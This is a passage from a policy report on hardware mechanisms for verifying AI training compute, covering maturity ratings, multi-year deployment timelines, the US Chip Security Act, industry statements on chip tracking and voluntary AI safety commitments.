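Some mechanisms have two ratings because a simple version is more developed than a secure one. Where published sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

Ansari then considered how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by companies. Domestic regulators can already use cloud companies' billing records and ability to cut off customers. A multilateral treaty would benefit most from on-chip metering, proofs of training, guarantee processors and off-switches, all of which still require R&D. It could also require several states to cryptographically approve each large training run, though he rated such a system as speculative.

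Ansari's central finding is that the mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature. Physical inspection and coarse power monitoring are exceptions because both suit a treaty well and can be deployed now, although inspection takes a lot of labour and power monitoring can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and classified work may be further along. They also leave out much of this comparison. None of the 20 mechanisms is a network gateway like Cankaya's, and PUFs appear only as a possible way to identify chips in a registry. By Ansari's criteria, a log based on a SIMPL system would probably count as speculative, because no manufactured device has a measured speed advantage over accelerators and custom chips.

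### How long each route would take

Even a finished design would take years to reach most frontier AI development. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all leading accelerators. Using data from Epoch AI, they estimate that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stopped being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between August 2030 and late 2034. The wait would be longer if the world's stock of AI chips grew more slowly, because older chips would make up a larger share.

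Ansari uses a different estimate and concludes that production and replacement would take six to eight years or more. He warns that governments may not have that long, because they can impose new hardware only while a few companies make almost all advanced chips. He suggests that this leverage could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario or 2036 in an optimistic one. A secret-free device would need the same years of production and replacement, plus the time it takes to develop a working version.

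Retrofits would be faster. Besides replacing the network controller, Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server. Firmware and software updates would be quicker still, but they rely on the chips' existing security, which *TEE.fail* showed to be weak against someone with physical access. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. This is still a design requirement, and nobody has yet tested the complete system against a determined opponent.

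This suggests starting with monitors outside the chip and adding on-chip mechanisms later if they are shown to work. Aarne and Petrie also expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" based on existing technology.

### What the law requires and what companies have promised

Current rules don't require chips to count anything. The EU's AI Act imposes extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The example run would stay under that threshold, but the developer reports how many operations a model used.

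The American proposal closest to a hardware requirement is the Chip Security Act, which concerns where exported chips are, not what they compute. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That article says the bill doesn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, but Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says it mandates location verification.

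The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, supports ZDNet Korea's account. The text allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require such a mechanism for exported chips, using techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. The department presumably couldn't use this provision to demand a device that nobody has built by then. Rehman also objects that the text doesn't require audits to be random, so owners might move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

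The bill is close to passing. On December 3, 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment. A separate bill would offer whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected from chip smugglers. It has passed the Senate, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

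The chip industry's position on tracking has shifted. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, Nvidia representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. According to Eastland, Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to use location software called Fleet Intelligence, which can also be used for US government audits.

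Broader AI safety commitments also don't cover chips. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

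Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. None of the three proposals is law, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

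In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the November summit, Trump said both sides wanted some joint guardrails but gave no details. Neither country has announced an agreement to count compute.

None of these bills, promises or talks, as reported, calls for secret-free hardware or for a compute log on the chip. The Chip Security Act is the most likely to lead to research on either because, according to Asianet Newsable, one provision would direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against chip misuse and theft.
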